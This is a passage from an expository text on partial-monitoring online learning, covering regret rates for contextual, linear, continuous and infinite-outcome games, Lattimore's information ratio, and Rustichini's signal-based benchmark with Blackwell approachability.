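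In another example, an action reveals the average loss of itself and its neighbours in an undirected graph. If there are three actions and all are connected, every action reveals the same average, so the learner can't compare any two actions and the game is hopeless. Removing the link between actions 1 and 3 makes the game learnable. The loss of action 1 is then three times the average from action 2 minus twice the average from action 3, and similar formulas give the other two losses. If each loss were reported separately, the fully connected graph would give full information, and removing the link would only reduce it.

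### Side information

In some games, the learner sees side information, or context, before each round. If all contexts share the same hidden vector, what the learner finds out in one can help in another. Kirschner and colleagues (2020) therefore require only that, for every context and every pair of actions available in it, the observations in *some* context span the difference between the two feature vectors. The game in a single context may then be hopeless on its own. For example, an email filter that must not show confidential emails to anyone could still learn from the other emails if the same hidden vector determines the losses for both.

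They prove regret of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, for learners who know how often each context occurs. The constant also depends on the contexts. If the only informative context appears in 1% of rounds, for instance, the learner may wait a long time between useful observations.

Balagopalan and colleagues keep the loss and feedback matrices of a finite game fixed and let only the outcome distribution depend on the context. They give the learner a class Q of candidate functions from contexts to outcome distributions and assume that one of these functions is correct. They also require all-pairs global observability and no degenerate or duplicate actions. An adversary may choose the contexts.

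For a finite class Q, with v\* as the largest score, the regret is then of order

(N v\* T)^{2/3} (ln |Q|)^{1/3}.

This bound has the same form as the one for FeedExp3, except that the logarithm contains the number of candidate functions instead of the number of actions. A million candidates contribute a factor of only about 2.4. If the game is locally observable and each action has at most s symbols, the bound is of order sN√(T ln |Q|).

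The lower bounds for games without context still apply, because a game without context is a contextual game whose context never changes. But they hold only if the class Q contains the distributions the opponent needs. If Q leaves out the pairs of distributions that look alike to the learner, the learner may succeed even though the matrices fail global observability, as in the example where outcome 6 never occurs. Global observability is then sufficient for learning but not necessary.

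### Continuous action sets

In the linear model with a fixed hidden vector, the line between learnable and hopeless games also survives infinitely many actions. Assume that the action set is compact, the observation matrices vary continuously, and the hidden vector can be any vector up to some length. If the span condition fails, some vector v changes a loss difference but no observation. Under θ = εv and θ = −εv, the learner then sees the same noise. Whatever it plays, its excess losses in the two cases add up to

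ε (max_x ⟨x, v⟩ − min_x ⟨x, v⟩)

per round, which is positive, so one of the two regrets is linear. If the span condition holds, the alignment constant is finite, and the T^{2/3} bound by Kirschner and colleagues applies without any change.

The dividing line between easy and hard games is less clear, because the shape of the action set matters. If the set is convex with a boundary that curves everywhere, like that of a ball, global observability alone is provably enough for regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

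A rough calculation shows why. After m rounds of exploration, the estimate of θ has an error of order 1/√m. If the action set has corners, as it does with finitely many actions, acting on this estimate can add regret of order 1/√m per round, and balancing m against T/√m gives the usual T^{2/3}. If the boundary is curved, the same error moves the chosen action only slightly along the boundary, and the loss is flat to first order around the best action. The extra loss is therefore of order 1/m per round, and balancing m against T/m gives √T.

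Flat spots can prevent regret of order √T. Kirschner and colleagues cite a closely related bandit problem in which this rate is possible on an ordinary ball but not on the unit ball of a p-norm with p > 2. If an error of size η near a flat spot adds order η^s to the loss, with s between 1 and 2, the rough calculation suggests regret of order T^{2/(2+s)}, which lies between √T and T^{2/3}.

In 2020, researchers had not yet found conditions that determine the exact rate for every continuous action set. In October 2025, Di Gennaro and colleagues wrote that compact action sets still had no full classification, even against stochastic opponents.

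### Infinitely many outcomes

Feedback graphs and linear games have infinitely many possible outcomes, but a vector with finitely many entries describes each outcome. Lattimore drops this restriction and requires only that the number of actions be finite. He shows that for every exponent between 1/2 and 1, some game has minimax regret that grows like T to that power, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T, so there is no longer a gap between T^{2/3} and T.

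His construction combines infinitely many versions of the two-action game in Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2018 paper, where the scores grow with the number of symbols, F. His version with F symbols has 2F − 1 outcomes and losses of 0 and g instead of 0 and 1.

In each round, the opponent chooses both F and the outcome, and the learner finds out F together with its symbol. The gap is g = F^{−r}, where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

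One action is better on odd outcomes and the other on even ones. Apart from the symbols at the ends, each symbol covers one odd outcome and the even outcome next to it. The opponent can therefore move probability from odd to even outcomes, by amounts that rise and fall gradually along the list, and almost all the changes in symbol frequencies cancel. For large F, a shift that changes the best action alters each symbol's frequency by a relative amount of about 1/F, so the learner needs on the order of F² rounds to detect it.

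If the opponent picks F of order √T, the learner can't detect the shift in time and has regret of order gT = T^{1−r/2}. The learner can also guarantee regret of this order. It can ignore rounds with F above √T, because they add at most T · T^{−r/2} to the regret. In the remaining rounds, its scores are at most of order F^{1−r}, or T^{(1−r)/2}, and the noise adds at most √T times that, or T^{1−r/2} again. With r = 1/2 and a million rounds, the opponent uses about 1,000 symbols and a gap of 0.03, and the regret is of order T^{3/4}, or about 32,000. With r = 0.2, the regret is of order T^{0.9}.

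Each of the finite games in this construction is easy, with regret of order √T if the opponent has to stay in that game. The combined game also has exact scores for every outcome, using only the two actions being compared, but these scores have no upper bound, so they don't give regret of order √T. In the extreme case r = 0, where g is always 1, the opponent's strategy gives linear regret. No shift in that game is invisible, but for any horizon some shift is close enough to invisible to cause this regret. So with infinitely many outcomes, a game can have exact scores and still not be learnable.

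### The information ratio

To find the exponent in general, Lattimore compares the regret in a single round with the information gained in it. Suppose the outcome distribution is one of finitely many candidates p_x, with known prior probabilities μ_x. Let p̄ be their average, weighted by the prior. If the learner draws its action from π, its expected regret in this round is

Δ(π, μ) = Σ_x μ_x (Σ_i π_i ⟨ℓ_i, p_x⟩ − min_j ⟨ℓ_j, p_x⟩).

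The information gain adds up the relative entropies between the symbol distribution under the average and under each candidate:

I(π, μ) = Σ_i π_i Σ_x KL(S_i p̄, S_i p_x).

Here S_i p stands for the distribution of symbols under p, even if there are infinitely many outcomes. For an exponent λ > 1, the information ratio is Δ(π, μ)^λ / I(π, μ). The learner picks π to make it small, and the opponent picks the prior to make that minimum large. Since Δ is at most 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, a larger λ makes the ratio smaller. Let λ\* be the point above which the ratio stays bounded for all priors. Lattimore's theorem for games with finitely many actions is

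limsup_{T→∞} (ln R_T / ln T) = 1 − 1/λ\*,

where R_T is the minimax regret.

The spam filter shows how this reproduces the familiar rates. Let the share of spam be 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, with equal prior probability:

- **Labels come with every guess.** Guessing has an expected regret of ε and an information gain of order ε². The ratio is of order ε^{λ−2}, which stays bounded as ε shrinks if λ is at least 2. The exponent is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.
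- **Labels come only from asking, with c = 1.** If the filter asks with probability a, its regret is about ε + a/2 and its information gain is of order aε². The best a is of order ε, which makes the ratio of order ε^{λ−3}. It stays bounded if λ is at least 3, and the exponent is 2/3.
- **No labels at all.** The information gain is zero but the regret isn't, so the ratio is infinite for every λ and the exponent is 1.

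As in Lattimore and Szepesvári's information-theoretic proof, a bounded ratio limits the total regret because the learner can gain only a limited amount of information. Here that amount grows only logarithmically with T, and Hölder's inequality gives regret of order T^{1−1/λ}, up to logarithms. Lattimore turns this idea into an algorithm using exploration by optimisation. For the lower bound, he shows that an opponent who draws every outcome from one well-chosen distribution can force regret with the same exponent. An adversary that varies its choices over time can therefore increase the regret only by factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of T.

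The theorem determines the power of T in the regret but not slower factors, so when the exponent is 1, it doesn't settle whether the average regret tends to zero. A small change to Lattimore's construction shows that it can. If the losses differ by 1/ln F instead of F^{−r}, for F ≥ 2, an opponent who picks F of order √T forces regret of order T/ln T. A learner who ignores all rounds with F above T^{1/4} loses at most order T/ln T on them and has regret of order at most T^{3/4} on the rest. The average regret therefore shrinks at the rate 1/ln T, even though the exponent is 1, as in a hopeless game.

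## What can a learner still achieve in a hopeless game?

In a hopeless game, a learner can still do about as well as someone who knows the symbol frequencies in advance and prepares for the worst outcomes consistent with them. This is a weaker goal than matching the best action in hindsight, but a learner can reach it in every finite game.

Whether a game is hopeless depends on the benchmark as much as on the game. The usual classification, which Di Gennaro and colleagues still used in 2025, compares the learner with the best constant action in hindsight. In matching pennies in the dark, that benchmark depends on information the learner can never obtain. A learner that tosses a fair coin in each round can have linear regret, even though it has no evidence that would justify playing differently.

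### A benchmark based on the signals

In 1999, Rustichini proposed a benchmark that uses only what the signals can reveal. Two outcome distributions p and q belong to the same group if S_k p = S_k q for every action k, so that no action distinguishes them. A mixed action π plays each action i with probability π_i. Its worst-case loss at p is the largest expected loss it can have anywhere in p's group:

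W(π, p) = max { Σ_i π_i ⟨ℓ_i, q⟩ : S_k q = S_k p for every k }.

The benchmark W\*(p) is the smallest worst-case loss of any mixed action. If p̄ is the vector of outcome frequencies over T rounds, the Rustichini regret is

Σ_t L(I_t, J_t) − T · W\*(p̄).

Lugosi and colleagues argue that a learner couldn't guarantee a lower loss even if it knew the symbol frequencies exactly. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, each group contains a distribution under which every action has an expected loss of at least W\*. An opponent who draws outcomes from this distribution produces the same symbol frequencies as one who draws from any other distribution in the group.

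In matching pennies in the dark, all outcome distributions are in one group. A learner that plays action 1 with probability π loses π per round on average if the opponent always plays 1, and 1 − π if the opponent always plays 2. The larger of these losses is smallest at π = 1/2, so the benchmark is 1/2 per round. A learner that tosses a fair coin therefore has zero expected Rustichini regret. The benchmark has to allow mixed actions, since either constant action has a worst-case loss of 1.

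In other hopeless games, the learner can still find out something useful. Consider the game where each outcome consists of two bits, action 1 loses when the bits differ, action 2 loses when they agree, and each action reveals only one bit. Suppose each bit is 1 in 90% of rounds. The bits can then differ in at most 20% of rounds, so action 1 loses at most 0.2 per round on average. The benchmark is therefore 0.2, while a learner that chose by coin toss in every round would lose 0.5 per round on average, 0.3 more than the benchmark. If each bit is 1 in half the rounds, the bits could always agree or never agree, so the benchmark is 1/2.

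### The game with losses from 1 to 6

In this game, action 1's loss is the outcome's number, action 2's loss is seven minus that number, and both actions show the symbol z for outcomes 5 and 6. Suppose each symbol appears as often as it would if the outcomes were uniform. If every z comes from outcome 5, the average loss is 10/3 for action 1 and 11/3 for action 2. If every z comes from outcome 6, the two averages are swapped.

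If the learner plays action 1 with probability π, its worst-case loss is the larger of 10/3 + π/3 and 11/3 − π/3. This is smallest at π = 1/2, where both expressions equal 3.5. Equal mixing has an expected loss of 3.5 on every outcome, because the two actions' losses add up to 7 on each one.

The best action in hindsight can reach 10/3, which is 1/6 lower. Over T rounds, this difference adds up to the linear regret of T/6 that no strategy can avoid when the opponent uses these frequencies. Rustichini's benchmark excludes this difference, so equal mixing has no regret against it here.

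At other frequencies, the learner may do better than by mixing equally. Action 1's average loss is the average outcome. This lies between m₅, the average if every z stands for 5, and m₆, the average if every z stands for 6. The benchmark is the smallest of 3.5, m₆ and 7 − m₅.

| Observed frequencies | Range of the average outcome | Benchmark | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% outcome 2, 30% z | 2.9 to 3.2 | 3.2 | play action 1 |
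| 60% outcome 2, 40% z | 3.2 to 3.6 | 3.5 | mix equally |
| 40% outcome 2, 60% z | 3.8 to 4.4 | 3.2 | play action 2 |

In the first and last rows, the signals determine which action is better even though they don't determine its loss. A learner with small Rustichini regret must play that action most of the time.

### How fast the regret per round vanishes

Rustichini proved that in every finite game, the learner has a strategy whose long-run average regret is at most zero with probability one, whatever the opponent does. So no finite game is hopeless under this benchmark. The proof did not give a convergence rate or a practical algorithm.

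Lugosi and colleagues supplied both in 2007. Their rates depend on whether the signals are fixed or random and on whether the learner's action affects them. Kwon and Perchet (2017), in *Online learning and Blackwell approachability with partial monitoring*, gave efficient strategies that improve the rates for random signals. In terms of total regret, leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

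| Signals | Lugosi and colleagues | Kwon and Perchet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, same for every action | √T | √T |
| Random, same for every action | T^{3/4} | √T |
| Fixed, may depend on the action | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} |
| Random, may depend on the action | T^{4/5} | T^{2/3} |

Over a million rounds, T^{4/5} is about 63,000 and T^{2/3} is 10,000. Kwon and Perchet credit a 2011 paper by Perchet with the first T^{2/3} regret bound for general random signals.

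An example from Lugosi and colleagues shows why random signals can make learning harder. Restated as losses, action 1 loses 0 on outcome 1 and 1 on outcomes 2 and 3, while action 2 always loses 1/2. Outcome 1 produces the symbol a, and outcome 3 produces b. Outcome 2 produces b with a small probability ε and a otherwise. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the learner sees b in 2% of rounds. If every b comes from outcome 3, action 1 loses only 0.02 per round. If every b comes from outcome 2, that outcome must occur in 20% of rounds, and action 1 loses 0.2 per round. The benchmark is therefore 0.2. It rises by 0.1 for each extra percentage point of b until it reaches 1/2, so an error in the estimated frequency of b becomes ten times as large in the benchmark.

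No strategy can guarantee Rustichini regret of lower order than T^{2/3} in every game. In the label-efficient game, asking for the label reveals the outcome, so each group contains only one distribution and Rustichini regret equals ordinary regret. The lower bound of order T^{2/3} on ordinary regret in that game therefore also applies to Rustichini regret.

### Approachability

Rustichini's proof and many of the later algorithms rely on approachability, a theory David Blackwell introduced in 1956. It concerns repeated games in which each round produces a vector, such as a cost and a delay, instead of a single loss. The learner tries to make the average vector approach a given target set, whatever the opponent does.

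Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2011), in *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring*, summarise Blackwell's result that a closed convex target is approachable exactly when, for every mixed action of the opponent, the learner has a reply whose expected vector lies in the target. The learner doesn't have to know the opponent's mixed action in advance. If the average vector so far lies outside the target, the learner finds the closest point c of the target. It then chooses a mixed action that keeps the expected vector on the target's side of the plane through c perpendicular to the line from c to the average, whatever the opponent plays.

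If d_t is the distance from the target after t rounds, this choice gives, on average,

(t + 1)² d_{t+1}² ≤ t² d_t² + K,

where K depends only on the size of the vectors. Adding up these inequalities gives T² d_T² ≤ KT, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as √(K/T).

For Rustichini regret, the vector contains the learner's loss and what Kwon and Perchet call the flag, meaning the symbol distributions that the outcome would produce under each action. The target is the set of loss-flag pairs in which the loss is no higher than the benchmark for that flag. This set is convex because the benchmark is always the smallest of finitely many linear functions, as it was with 3.5, m₆ and 7 − m₅.

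The learner sees neither its loss nor the full flag, so Blackwell's method doesn't apply directly. Perchet showed that with partial monitoring, a closed convex target is approachable exactly when every flag has a mixed action that keeps all the vectors compatible with that flag inside the target. For Rustichini regret, the mixed action with the smallest worst-case loss given the flag does this by definition, so the target is approachable in every finite game.

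An efficient algorithm is harder to find. Mannor and colleagues treat the payoff in each round as a set of possible vectors and require the whole set of possible averages to approach the target. For a class of games that includes regret minimisation, their method needs a constant amount of computation per round, whereas the computation in earlier methods typically grew exponentially with the number of past rounds. Kwon and Perchet divide the possible flags into finitely many regions on which the worst case is linear, and use these regions to build a larger game with full information. The learner must still play every action occasionally to estimate the flag, and balancing this exploration against the noise gives the T^{2/3} rate.

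### Rates between √T and T^{2/3}

Under ordinary regret, no finite game has a rate between √T and T^{2/3}. Such rates are possible under Rustichini's benchmark. Lattimore constructed a finite game whose Rustichini regret grows like T^{4/7}, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. The same game is hopeless under ordinary regret.

The game has nine actions and eight outcomes. Let p_1, …, p_8 be the outcome probabilities. Four of the actions reveal nothing, and at every p at least one of them is optimal:

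| Action | Worst-case loss | Optimal if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p_1 + p_5 + min(p_2, p_4) + p_6 | p_6 ≤ p_8 |
| 2 | p_1 + p_5 + min(p_2, p_4) + p_8 | p_8 ≤ p_6 |
| 3 | p_1 + p_5 + p_2 + min(p_6, p_8) | p_2 ≤ p_4 |
| 4 | p_1 + p_5 + p_4 + min(p_6, p_8) | p_4 ≤ p_2 |

Let u = p_4 − p_2 and v = p_8 − p_6. To find an optimal action, the learner needs the sign of u or the sign of v, but not both. Actions 5 to 7 together reveal u, and their worst-case loss exceeds the benchmark by (|u| + |v|)/4. Learning v requires actions 8 and 9, which always have a loss of 2, at least 1 more than the benchmark.

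Against a stochastic opponent, the learner can first play every action about T^{4/7} times to estimate u and v with errors of order T^{−2/7}. If either number is clearly larger than this error, the learner knows its sign and can play optimally from then on. Otherwise both are small, so actions 5 to 7 are nearly optimal. Playing them about T^{6/7} times adds only order T^{4/7} to the regret and reduces the error in u to order T^{−3/7}. If the sign of u is still unclear, |u| is so small that choosing wrongly between actions 3 and 4 adds at most order T^{4/7} to the regret over the whole game.

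The opponent can force this rate by choosing v = ±T^{−2/7} and u = ±T^{−3/7} at random. For a game of a million rounds, the magnitudes of v and u are about 0.019 and 0.003, and T^{4/7} is about 2,700.

Lattimore extended the construction to more such quantities and conjectured that the possible exponents for finite games are exactly 0, 1/2, and 2^i/(2^{i+1} − 1) for i ≥ 1 (2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on). The information ratio determines each game's exponent, but Lattimore didn't prove that no other exponents occur.

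### What the weaker benchmark can hide

A learner with no Rustichini regret can still have large ordinary regret. Suppose that in each round it can pay 0.9 to insure against a possible loss of 1, and it never finds out whether the loss would have occurred. Insuring has the smallest worst-case loss, so the benchmark is 0.9 and a learner that always insures has no Rustichini regret. But if the loss would never have occurred, its ordinary regret is 0.9 per round.

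A learner that insures in a random 10% of rounds has an ordinary regret of at most 0.09 per round on any sequence. But if the loss would have occurred in every round, it loses 0.99 per round on average, which is 0.09 above Rustichini's benchmark. This learner does better than the first by the ordinary benchmark but worse by Rustichini's, because minimising the worst-case loss isn't the same as minimising the worst-case regret.

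Rustichini regret can be misleading even in a globally observable game. In the game with losses 0, 1, 10 and 11, suppose the outcome is always 1, so that action 1 loses 0 and action 2 loses 1. Outcome 3 gives the same signals, but the better action loses 10 under that outcome. The benchmark is therefore 10, and a learner that always plays action 2 beats it by 9 per round, although action 2 is the worse action.

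Lattimore's definition avoids this by using the worst-case loss of the learner's mixed action instead of its actual loss. Action 2 then has a loss of 11 against a benchmark of 10, so its regret is 1 per round, as it should be. When every loss difference is observable, moving within a group changes the losses of all actions equally, so using the worst case doesn't affect the comparison between them. Lattimore proves that the two kinds of regret have the same exponent in every globally observable game without degenerate actions.

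Kwon and Perchet write more broadly that the two notions coincide whenever ordinary regret can be minimised. Lattimore gives a counterexample with degenerate actions:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of action 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of actions 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feedback of actions 1 and 2 | a | a | a | a |
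| Feedback of action 3 | b | a | b | a |
| Feedback of action 4 | a | b | b | a |

The frequency of b under action 3 minus its frequency under action 4 equals p_1 − p_2, the loss difference between actions 1 and 2, so the game is globally observable. It isn't locally observable, because the two informative actions can be much worse than the others. Its ordinary minimax regret is of order T^{2/3}.

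Suppose outcomes 1 and 2 each occur half the time. Actions 1 and 2 then lose 1/2 per round on average, and action 3 loses 2. But an equal mix of outcomes 3 and 4 would produce the same symbol frequencies, and every action loses 2 on both of those outcomes, so the benchmark is 2. A learner that plays action 3 in every round has no Rustichini regret, even by Lattimore's stricter definition, but its ordinary regret is 3/2 per round.

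Gathering information adds little to the Rustichini regret, because this regret is measured against the worst case. At any p, actions 3 and 4 exceed the benchmark by only 2|p_1 − p_2|, which is small exactly when the learner needs many observations. The Rustichini regret is therefore at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, while the ordinary regret is of order T^{2/3}.

### Adding an action that reveals the difference

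Changing the game, where possible, avoids these problems. If matching pennies in the dark is given an extra action that always loses 1 and reveals the opponent's choice, it becomes the label-efficient game, where ordinary regret is of order T^{2/3}. The destructive test in Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's factory example serves the same purpose.

The new action only has to provide the missing part of the loss difference between neighbouring actions, even if it doesn't reveal the outcome. In the game with two bits, it's enough to learn whether the bits agree, without seeing either of them. In the game with losses from 1 to 6, a check that reports only whether the outcome was 6 makes every loss difference observable.

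The regret rate depends on the check's loss. Suppose this loss is the same on every outcome. If it is more than 1 but at most 3.5, the check is at least as good as the two original actions wherever they tie, so the game is locally observable and the regret is of order √T. If it is more than 3.5, the regret is of order T^{2/3}.

Adding a check can help the learner even when the check has a high loss. Suppose its loss is always 6, the first four outcomes have probability 1/6 each, and z stands for 5 in every round or for 6 in every round. The learner can check forty times, then play action 2 if it has found a 6 and action 1 if it hasn't. Over those forty rounds, it loses about 107 more than it would with the best action. If z stands for 6, the probability that all forty checks miss it is (2/3)^40, less than one in ten million. The expected regret over a million rounds is therefore about 107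 in either case. Without the check, every strategy has an expected regret of at least about 167,000 in one of the two cases.
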